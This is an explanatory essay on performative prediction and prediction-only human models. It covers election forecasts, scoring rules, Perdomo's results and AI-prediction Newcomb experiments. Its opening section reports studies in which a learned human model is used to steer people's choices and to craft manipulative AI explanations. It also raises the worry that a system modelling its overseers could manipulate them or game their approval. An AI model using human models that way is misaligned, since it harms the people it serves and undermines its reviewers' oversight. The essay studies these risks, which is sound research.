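# Performative Prediction and Prediction-Only Human Models

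## What a prediction-only human model is and how its outputs reach people

In machine learning, a performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic service that forecasts an empty road can fill that road with drivers. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. Unlike an eclipse forecast, a forecast about people can change its outcome, because people read it and because banks, hospitals and websites act on it.

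A prediction-only human model is a learned model of people's choices or beliefs that its builders use to forecast or infer, but never to select actions. It might estimate which of two products a customer will buy, or infer a colleague's goals from her habits. A person or a separate program then decides what to do with the prediction. The idea is part of AI safety research, where researchers worry about systems that model people well enough to manipulate them. The restriction leaves open whether such a model still changes the people it predicts once somebody reads or uses its outputs, and which conditions would prevent that.

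### Why keep the model away from the planner

This worry has experimental support. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used records of 484 people playing a simple game. On each trial the player picks the left or right square, then sees a smiley face (a reward) or a sad one. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next, to predict each player's next pick. They then froze that network and trained a second program against it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. On each trial, the second program decided in advance which squares would give a reward, and it earned a reward whenever the simulated player picked a target square. Each square had to carry exactly 25 rewards over the whole game, so the program could not simply put all the rewards on the target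 square.

When 157 new people played against this program, they picked the target square 70% of the time, where equal rewards would suggest 50%. The program put the target's rewards on trials when the player was likely to pick it, and the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to pick that one. This required a good forecast of the player's next pick on each trial. The network only supplied that forecast, and the program around it used the forecast to steer the player.

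This kind of manipulation also works outside games with rewards. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin modelled how people combine an AI recommendation with an explanation of it, using between 42 and 80 participants for each of four tasks. They then searched for altered explanations that would push people towards chosen decisions while still supporting the original recommendation. The altered explanations made people's judgements measurably less fair between groups, and participants mostly noticed nothing odd. With a benign target, the same method improved decisions in most tasks. Some people resist manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to people's behaviour in reward games. They found that 36% of subjects were resistant, and they could predict susceptibility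 from behaviour before any manipulation began. Such predictions could help protect people, but a would-be manipulator could use them too.

The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* states, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." If a system has a good psychological model of its overseers, a modest bug or a badly specified goal can lead it to use that model against them. Such a model can also make the system's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and the reviewers like the design. If the system has a model of what reviewers approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the trains will run well.

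The essay recommends more research on systems with no human models. It concedes that this is hard, since a transit network is for people, and even abstract puzzles reflect the people who wrote them. Builders who need a human model can instead restrict its use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defends this restriction by arguing that a system can model agents, including humans, without being an agent itself. That seems right, but it only partly answers the essay, because the system still contains knowledge about people, and Dezfouli and colleagues needed only a second program to use such knowledge.

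### Inferring what someone wants

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Software that treats people as roughly optimal would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over a paper that would miss its deadline. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and tries instead to learn how a person plans, including their mistakes. If w is the situation, r is what the person wants (a "reward function", which attaches a value to each action in each state), and D is the person's way of planning, then the observed behaviour is D(w, r). The method first trains a neural network to stand in for D, using tasks where r is already known, until the network's output matches the person's choices. It then keeps the network fixed, adjusts r on a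 new task until the output matches what the person did, and reports that r as what the person wants.

The system that acts for the person needs only r, not D, which records where the person makes mistakes. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives an example with a robot assistant. The planner's prompt contains the inferred preference, the instruction, a description of the scene and a list of possible actions, but not the record of behaviour from which the preference was inferred. The paper compares this with an end-to-end version, in which the planner gets the behavioural record directly.

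A person's wants cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, however much data there is. Any set of wants fits the same behaviour if the planner ignores wants and always does what the person did. A perfect planner also behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that people plan alike across similar tasks, and that either people are close to optimal or the software knows their wants in some cases. Even so, their results on simulated people in a small navigation world were mixed. Learning the planner beat assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation was much bigger than the gain. That loss may reflect the networks of 2019, but better networks would not remove the need for assumptions.

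### Predicting what people will choose

Predicting people's choices is easier than explaining them, and prediction has improved a lot. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. The training set, Psych-101, transcribes 160 psychology experiments into plain language and includes 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in gambling games, memory tests, planning problems and other tasks. Training counted errors only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so the model learned to predict those responses rather than the experiment's instructions.

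Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each response a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models from cognitive science 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships.

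*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that success at predicting a person's next choice from their past ones does not guarantee success at generating a whole run of human-like choices. A specialised model beat Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning and for which Centaur had no training data. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, since it proposes no mechanism. The lack of a mechanism matters a good deal for inferring what people want, which requires separating their goals from their mistakes, but it matters much less for influence, because a forecast can sway its reader without one.

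Centaur is prediction-only in the tests above, but that term describes how a model is used, and a user can change the use. Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to find out which experimental designs would produce the largest effects on participants. Someone who does that is using the same model, with the same weights, to choose what to do to people.

### How the outputs get out

Suppose everyone keeps to the rule. Outputs still reach people by three routes.

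The plainest is that the person reads the prediction, as drivers read a traffic forecast and change roads.

An institution can also act on a prediction that the person may never see. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and gets the click as a result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant its model rates as risky, which makes default more likely.

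Later models also train on the behaviour that followed earlier predictions. A lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the old model's decisions determine which examples the new model trains on. Retraining can converge on a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, which researchers call performatively stable.

The ban on selecting actions does not close any of these routes, because in each one someone or something other than the model takes the action.

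### Reaction functions and scoring rules

The reaction function f gives the probability or value that results from announcing a prediction p. Suppose that when a service announces a probability p of a jam on the bridge, some drivers stay away, and the true probability becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the service announces 80%, the chance of a jam drops to 32%.

A fixed point is a prediction that is still correct after it is announced, so f(p) = p. For the bridge, the fixed point is 50%, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

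A prediction is self-defeating when announcing it pushes the outcome away from it, as with the jam. It is self-fulfilling when announcing it pulls the outcome towards it. For example, if a site displays a clip more prominently when it predicts a higher chance that a viewer will watch, a higher prediction leads to more views. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses "self-fulfilling" for any fixed point, but the two ideas are worth separating because a self-defeating forecast can also have a fixed point, as the bridge forecast does.

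A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, for instance, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of about −0.61 for saying 70%, and −0.76 for saying 90%. Centaur's training objective was this rule with the sign reversed.

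### Influence, incentive and choice among answers

The proviso in that definition raises three separate problems. For each case that follows, from election forecasts to AI oracles, the question is which of these problems it shows and which it removes.

Influence is the effect a prediction has on people because someone reads it or acts on it. Any predictor can have influence. For example, a forecast of rain leads people to buy umbrellas even if the forecaster has no interest in umbrella sales.

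Incentive is pressure from training, selection or scoring that favours some predictions because of their effects. Suppose the chance that a viewer on the video site watches is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the announced prediction. The fixed point is 40%, because announcing 40% makes the true figure 40%. Announcing 18% makes the true figure 29%, so the prediction is wrong by eleven points. Yet its expected logarithmic score is −0.64, better than the −0.67 for announcing 40%, because a 29% event is easier to predict than a 40% one. The scoring rule therefore rewards the predictor for influencing the outcome at the expense of accuracy. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the same distinction. They count forecasting the effects of one's own forecast as prediction, and choosing a forecast for the sake of those effects as agency.

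When several fixed points exist, the only freedom left to a predictor, or to the code around it, is to choose among them. Suppose people attend a street party only if they expect a crowd. Hardly anyone will come if the announced forecast is low, and a crowd will come if the forecast is high. Both forecasts are honest and both come true, so the choice between them can't be based on accuracy, yet it determines whether the party happens.

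A model can influence people even if its training gave it no incentive to do so. The experiments in Psych-101 were over before Centaur's training began, so Centaur could not improve its score by changing what participants did. Its forecasts can still influence participants who are shown them. Much the same is true of a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI system that is scored only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. This scoring does not reward the system for influencing readers, but people read its answers on the other occasions and can be influenced by them.

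## A published election forecast: when an announced prediction can still come true

Suppose a pollster learns from a private poll that a candidate will get 50% of the vote if she tells nobody. If she publishes the figure, some voters change their minds or stay at home, and the figure may turn out wrong. She could correct the forecast for this reaction, but voters would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on. This regress led Morgenstern to conclude in 1928 that accurate public forecasting of the economy was generally impossible.

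The sociologist Robert Merton took up the same worry in 1948, when he described the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that the problem goes beyond forecasting, because social scientists also test their theories by making predictions. Suppose an economist with a bad theory announces that wheat prices will rise. If farmers respond by holding back their wheat, the price does rise, and the bad theory seems to pass its test. A good theory can fail its test if people act to prevent what the economist has announced.

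In 1954 two papers argued that Morgenstern was wrong, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They argued that if a forecaster can predict correctly in private, a correct public prediction also exists, as long as people's reactions meet two conditions.

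### Why a correct announcement exists

Simon considered two ways voters might react to a forecast. In a bandwagon effect, some voters move towards the candidate who is ahead, which makes the reaction function f rise with the announced forecast p. In an underdog effect, some move towards the candidate who is behind, which makes f fall as p rises.

The argument holds whichever effect is stronger. It requires f to be bounded, which it is because a vote share lies between 0% and 100%, and continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump.

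The gap between the vote and the forecast is f(p) − p. If the pollster announces 0%, the gap cannot be negative, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote. If she announces 100%, the gap cannot be positive. The gap changes continuously as the announcement moves from 0% to 100%, so it must be zero for some announcement. That announcement is a fixed point, so it comes true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the vote up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal. For a single number, this is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends it to several quantities, such as the vote shares of five parties.

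Suppose voters assume a candidate is at 40%, and a private poll puts her at 50%. If the pollster announces a forecast p, her vote share becomes f(p) = 0.42 + 0.2p, a mild bandwagon effect. The 50% forecast would be correct if kept private, but if the pollster announces it, voters learn that the race is closer than they thought, and the candidate gets 52%. If the pollster announces 52%, she gets 52.4%. An announced forecast comes true only if p = 0.42 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.42/0.8 = 52.5%.

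In this example, repeated correction converges, with forecasts of 50%, 52%, 52.4%, 52.48% and so on towards 52.5%. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the 1954 result relied on this kind of convergence. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem. They were right, because a correct forecast can exist even when repeated correction never reaches it. Suppose a strong underdog effect gives a candidate 55% if her forecast is 49% or lower and 45% if it is 51% or higher, with her vote falling at a constant rate in between. Announcing 50% then produces exactly 50%. But a pollster who starts at 50.5% sees a result of 47.5%, corrects to that and sees 55%, corrects again and sees 45%, and then alternates between 55% and 45% forever.

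### When no announcement comes true

If voters' response to a forecast jumps instead of changing gradually, there may be no correct forecast to announce, even for a pollster who knows exactly how voters will react. Suppose a candidate gets 45% of the vote if the announced forecast is above 50%, and 55% otherwise. Every announcement is then wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to a result of 45% and a forecast of 50% or less leads to 55%.

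This matters because people's choices come in whole units. John Barrow, an astronomer, wrote in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". That is strictly correct, since a thousand voters can only produce vote shares in steps of 0.1%. But if those voters switch at different forecasts, the vote share moves in small steps, and some announcement will be correct to within about one step. The problem is serious when many people switch at the same threshold, as in the example above or when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a cut-off.

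*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that, in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct announcement exists, the pollster has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people believe her. Suppose only half the voters in the bandwagon example believe the forecast, and the rest still assume 40%. The reaction function becomes 0.46 + 0.1p, and the correct announcement falls from 52.5% to about 51.1%. A pollster who misjudges her credibility and announces 52.5% would see a result of 51.25%.

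Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement for some groups. Some people in the model are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Others are "trackers", who do the same as others. People revise their expectations after each mistake. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters do not know how far people believe them. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, she can be right in public even when she could not have been right in private, since the group will do whatever she announces. Several different forecasts could then come true, and the 1954 theorem does not help in choosing between them.

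### Do election forecasts change turnout?

Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967) summarised early research on how polls and election-night broadcasts affect voters. That research had found no evidence of a large net effect on results, but some evidence of small effects. Later work on the direction of the effect is mixed. A survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, found a bandwagon effect, with voters more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls, and no underdog effect. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that the published literature disagrees about how strong both effects are.

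A forecast can also change who votes. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of her expected share of the vote. A small lead in votes can mean a large chance of winning. A candidate with an expected vote share of 52%, and a standard error of 2 points, has about an 84% chance of winning.

In their first study, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some saw the preferred candidate's expected vote share, which was between 45% and 55%. Others saw the equivalent chance of winning, which ran from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both. People who saw a 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw the equivalent 87% chance expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Some of them had confused the two kinds of number.

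The second study was a voting game with 1,171 people, who each played five rounds. Players started with $15 and joined a random team in each round. They were told that voting, which cost $1, raised their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast with a vote share and a chance of winning. The researchers had set these numbers at random, but players believed they came from a poll of the other players.

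Players voted less when the forecast chance of winning was further from 50%. A chance 20 points away lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share. Its estimated effect per point was similar (0.13, compared with 0.17 for the chance of winning), but vote shares only ranged from 40% to 60%, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. On a standardised scale, Westwood and colleagues found that the chance of winning had a significantly larger effect than the vote share.

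Lower turnout does not necessarily make the forecast wrong. Suppose 51% of the public support a candidate, 60% of each side would normally vote, and a forecast gives her a 70% chance of winning. If turnout falls by 3.4 points on both sides, she still gets 51% of the vote. If it falls only among her supporters, she gets 49.5% and loses. In the game, the researchers found no sign that the effect differed between the leading and trailing teams. Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore rests on other evidence. In the first study, forecasts raised certainty more when the preferred candidate was ahead, and the websites that published such forecasts had left-leaning audiences.

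The paper drew criticism before it appeared in print. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment showed people were underconfident. People who saw an 87% chance did put the candidate's likelihood of winning at only 70% on average, but people who saw the equivalent vote share put it at 60%, so the probability format still made the race look less close. In similar experiments with Lucy Shen, Oleg Urminsky also found that the format changed people's beliefs, but found no significant effect on whether they intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues replied that stated intentions are a poor measure, since 93% of the people in their own first study said they would vote.

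Urminsky's stronger objection was that a probability misleads people little in a close race, where the two formats look much alike. It misleads them a lot in a lopsided race, but then a very large number of people would have to stay at home to change the winner. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He thought that Urminsky and Shen's null result was too noisy to settle anything, was generally sceptical that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, and concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election. That seems right. The game is good evidence that a forecast can lower people's willingness to pay a small amount to vote, but a $1 game is very different from a presidential election.

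The evidence that forecasts move markets is clearer. On the night of the 2018 US House elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning because its model handled partial vote counts incorrectly. Traders still seem to have acted on the forecast. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on a betting site rose above 50% and that US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

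### Learning to predict accurately without knowing the reaction

A reader of Gelman's post commented that a forecast should take its own publication into account. The 1954 papers showed that this is often possible in principle, but they gave no practical way to do it without knowing how people react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives one. The forecaster starts without knowing how people react, and can only announce predictions and observe the outcomes. The reaction can be any function, with any number of jumps, provided that outcomes stay within a fixed range and predictions change only the outcomes, not the facts the forecaster starts from, such as a person's age or medical history.

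The method uses algorithms that researchers designed for a harder game, in which an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. One of these, called K29, keeps a record of its past errors. Before each new prediction, it adds up these errors for every possible announcement p, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and from announcements close to p. A positive total means its past forecasts around p were too low on balance, and a negative total means they were too high. K29 then announces a p for which the total is zero, or 100% if the total is positive for every p, or 0% if it is negative for every p. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a p exists as long as the weighting is continuous. The forecaster chooses the weighting, so the public's reaction no longer has to be continuous.

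After n rounds, Perdomo's final predictor applies one of the n prediction rules it has used, chosen at random. Its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of observations halves that error.

If voters give 45% to anyone forecast above half and 55% otherwise, such a predictor would keep forecasting just above or just below 50%. Each forecast would miss by about five points, but the misses would cancel out over many rounds, so the average forecast would match the average vote. This result is more useful for a hospital or a school that makes thousands of predictions a year than for a pollster with one election every four years.

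Perdomo's standard of accuracy is outcome indistinguishability. Suppose a school predicts each pupil's chance of passing an exam, and we simulate a second set of results by flipping a weighted coin for each pupil, so that a pupil with a 70% forecast passes with probability 70%. A test is any rule that takes a pupil's details, forecast and result and returns a number. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a given collection of tests if every test has the same average on the real results as on the simulated ones. When results are either yes or no, this is equivalent to multicalibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the pupils with a 70% forecast pass, both overall and within each group that the tests can pick out.

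Forecasts that meet this standard can still have a large influence. As Perdomo notes, someone who looked only at the data might think the predictor was very accurate and had no effect on the outcomes.

### Accurate and still undesirable

The second half of Perdomo's paper shows that such a predictor can also be useless. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p, and the event then happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5. No single announcement is exactly right. But a predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and it can come arbitrarily close to passing every test that does not change abruptly with the forecast. It is useless because its announcements make the event close to a coin flip, which gives it an average squared error of about 0.25.

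If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the event happens 1% of the time, and if she announces 1, it happens 99% of the time. Either way, her average squared error is 0.01. Both announcements are slightly wrong, yet the accurate predictor's error is 25 times larger, the highest possible in this example. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest error once its effect on outcomes is counted. The accurate predictor is performatively stable but far from performatively optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" for lowering error by changing the outcomes, as opposed to "learning."

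Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. This follows if the aim is low error, but that is an odd goal here. If the forecast is about pupils dropping out of school, announcing 0 leads to almost no dropouts and announcing 1 leads almost every pupil to drop out, yet squared error scores the two equally. Perdomo recognises that social prediction needs better goals, and notes that the loss function can include them, for instance by rewarding good outcomes directly. But a system that chooses its announcements to bring about good outcomes is no longer a prediction-only model.

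## People told that an AI has predicted their choice

Voters react to forecasts they have seen, but people may also act differently when they know only that someone has predicted their choice, not what the prediction was. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data.

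### Two boxes and a hidden prediction

The studies use a low-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A participant can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B, and keeps whatever is inside. Box A always contains $1. Before choosing, the participant learns that an AI has already predicted the choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The participant does not know which prediction the AI made, and the contents can no longer change.

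Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. It pays $4 instead of $3 if Box B contains $3, and $1 instead of nothing if Box B is empty. The argument for taking only Box B ("one-boxing") is that if the AI predicts well, people who do so will usually get $3, while people who take both ("two-boxing") will usually get $1.

In Study 1, half of the 200 participants read that an AI had predicted their choice, and saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. The other half read that a random picker wheel had determined what was in Box B. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group.

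Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 new people, some of whom first chatted with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck and regret, then claimed to know what they would do next. Of those who had this chat, 42% one-boxed, compared with 45% of those who only read that an AI had made a prediction. With a random generator, the figure was 15.3%, whether or not people had first tried the generator out. Being told that an AI had made a prediction seems to have been enough to increase one-boxing, even without the chat.

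Across both studies, the odds of one-boxing (the number who one-boxed divided by the number who did not) were 3.39 times as high with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. About 43% of the people facing the AI gave up a dollar. That cost the group 10.7% of what it could have earned if Box B always contained $3, and 42.9% if Box B was always empty.

People need very little evidence to believe that an AI can predict their choices. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their investing and attributed them to an AI, astrology or a personality test. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. On average, participants rated the astrological predictions as less valid than the AI's by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Lee and colleagues did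 not measure whether anyone then invested differently.

### Interviews, phone plans and human experts

The 303 people in Study 3 read three invented situations with the same structure. In one, a phone company has already decided which customers will get a cheaper plan, based on a prediction of who will use little data. A customer then receives an offer of 5GB of free data. Accepting it cannot affect the company's decision, so turning it down is like leaving the dollar in Box A. The other two involved a job interview and work on a freelancing site.

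People gave up the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The gap between the human expert and the AI was modest (p = 0.032), but it means the effect is not specific to AI. These choices were hypothetical, and a few participants gave reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem, such as not wanting to work for a company that hires this way.

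### Why people took only Box B

Naito and Shirado explain the results by distinguishing two ways of reasoning. Someone who reasons causally considers what the choice will cause, and takes both boxes because the contents of Box B are already fixed. Someone who reasons evidentially treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and so expects Box B to contain $3 if they decide to take only that box.

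An evidential reasoner should take one box only if they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth 3p dollars on average and two-boxing is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), which is less only when p is above two-thirds. Before revealing the contents, the researchers asked participants in Study 2 how often the AI would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average answer was about 62%. At that accuracy one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so the average participant should have taken both boxes under either evidential or causal reasoning.

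Some people rated the AI's accuracy well above the average. But one-boxers did not rate it significantly higher than two-boxers did, so belief in the AI's accuracy cannot explain the choices by itself. The researchers therefore add a second factor, "internal coherence", which is how far people expect to act as they anticipated they would. In their view, a person with high coherence who also believes in the AI comes to treat the prediction and the choice as linked, which they call "predictive binding".

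The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices in Study 2 and scored each on how well it would predict new data, with lower scores being better. A model with only causal reasoning scored 729.2, one with only evidential reasoning scored 716.0, and a mixture of the two scored 713.0, barely better than evidential reasoning alone. The mixture puts the share of evidential reasoning at 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator, but the probability that the share is higher with the AI is only 82.6%, which the researchers acknowledge is not decisive. The random condition could show little about the share of evidential reasoning, because both kinds of reasoning favour two-boxing by exactly a dollar for anyone who thinks the generator is right half the time.

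Participants' explanations are also mixed. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to earn the most was to commit to Box B, which is evidential reasoning. But three of the six comments quoted from one-boxers describe trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. This is a mistake, because if the AI expected them to take both boxes, Box B was empty and one-boxing paid nothing. They made this mistake even though they had passed a comprehension check. Some of the effect may therefore come from people who got the rules backwards while trying to outwit the AI.

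Earlier experiments on Newcomb's problem are also a reason for caution. Shafir and Tversky, in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice, and 65% one-boxed. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, found that 85% one-boxed in their first experiment and 34% in their second. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the predictor used information collected beforehand, asked comprehension questions about the cases where the prediction is wrong, and recruited people from a different website. Both experiments excluded about 70% of participants, mostly for failing checks. Greene and colleagues suspect that many one-boxers tacitly assume that their choice affects where the money is. That would explain Naito and Shirado's results about as well as predictive binding does.

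The share of people who one-box depends heavily on wording, so neither 41% nor 45% should be read as a general rate. The difference between the AI and random-device groups is more reliable because both groups faced the same payoffs and the difference appeared in two separate samples. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication yet.

### When the same prediction repeats

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds against an AI and saw its prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half, regardless of what they had chosen in earlier rounds.

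When the AI always predicted two-boxing, its accuracy rose from 48.5% in the first round to 69.3% in the last, because people switched to taking both boxes. When it always predicted one-boxing, its accuracy stayed at about 50%.

Naito and Shirado see this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and in a sense it is, but ordinary learning could explain it. People who one-boxed against the AI that always predicted two-boxing got nothing, saw why, and could earn a dollar by switching. Learning does not so easily explain why 31% of this group were still one-boxing in the last round. That is twice the rate among people given the random generator in Study 2, although the comparison is loose because they played only once.

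The result also shows how selecting for accuracy could create an incentive to make predictions that reduce participants' earnings. Suppose a developer tried both rules and kept whichever was more accurate after five rounds. The developer would keep the rule that always predicts two-boxing. Under that rule, Box B is always empty and nobody earns more than a dollar a round, while under the other rule everybody earns at least $3. This would happen even if the developer neither wanted participants to earn less nor knew that the predictions affected them.

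### Influence without a real predictor

None of the AI systems in these studies made real predictions. In Study 1, for example, the program "predicted" one-boxing for everyone. The studies therefore isolate the effect of believing in a predictor. No training could have favoured predictions for their effects, so the influence on participants' choices arose without any incentive to produce it.

The participants also had not seen the prediction when they first chose. A prediction kept secret from the person it concerns may therefore still influence them, if they know that it exists and that something depends on it. An applicant who believes that an employer's software predicts loyalty might turn down other interviews without seeing a score.

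It is much less clear how people would respond to an accurate predictor. Naito and Shirado expect that proven accuracy would strengthen the effect. If an AI were right 77% of the time, one-boxers would earn $2.31 on average, despite giving up the sure dollar, while two-boxers would earn $1.69. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether one-boxing in such a case is rational.

A predictor may reach such accuracy just by sorting people into groups, as Neal (2026) describes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the rest to a group in which 55% would. A predictor that knows these figures, and sometimes randomises, can be right 77% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Neal still recommends taking both boxes in that case, since the choice does not change what is in them.

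A predictor of this kind that truthfully announced its accuracy would face a problem like the pollster's, because the announcement would affect the choices it had to predict. If people heard that it was 70% accurate, they might behave in a way that lowered its best possible accuracy to 65%, and announcing 65% might lower it to 60%. Neal thinks some accuracy above 50% would probably still be correct after it was announced, but he treats this as an empirical question. The experiments so far have not tested it because they used fake predictors.

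The other gap is that the stakes were low. Neal objects that Shafir and Tversky's participants were playing for about a dollar, so they may have cared about things other than money and may not have thought for long. The same objection applies to Naito and Shirado's game. The job interview in Study 3 has higher stakes, but it is hypothetical.

### Groups that decide whether to trust a forecast

Each person in Naito and Shirado's studies chose alone. When people's results depend on each other's choices, a forecast of the group's behaviour can matter more, because each person uses it to guess what the others will do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model and simulations of a collective-risk game, in which a group avoids a disaster only if enough of its members contribute to preventing it.

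Suppose ten neighbours have $10 each, and each can pay $2 towards a flood wall. If at least five pay, everyone's remaining money is safe. If fewer pay, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses what they have left. Paying is worthwhile only for someone who expects exactly four others to pay, because then the $2 saves $4 on average. With any other number, paying doesn't change the risk.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a list of who will pay, and everyone believes it. If the list has five names, each of the five sees four other names and pays, and the rest see that the wall is already safe and keep their money. The forecast comes true, and the group ends up with $90. If the list is empty, nobody pays, so the forecast again comes true, but the group ends up with only $60 on average. As with the street party, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

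Retraining makes the bad outcome likely. If the first list has seven names, everyone assumes that the wall is safe and nobody pays. If the forecaster then predicts that people will repeat what they just did, the next list is empty, and every forecast from then on is perfectly accurate. A first list with four names produces six payers, which is enough for that round, but the next list has six names and nobody pays. The neighbours keep paying in later rounds only if the first list has five names. If the first list is equally likely to have any number of names from zero to ten, the chance that it has five is 1 in 11. Góis and colleagues prove that, when everyone in a group affects everyone else and trusts the forecast completely, the chance of ending with no cooperation approaches certainty as the group grows.

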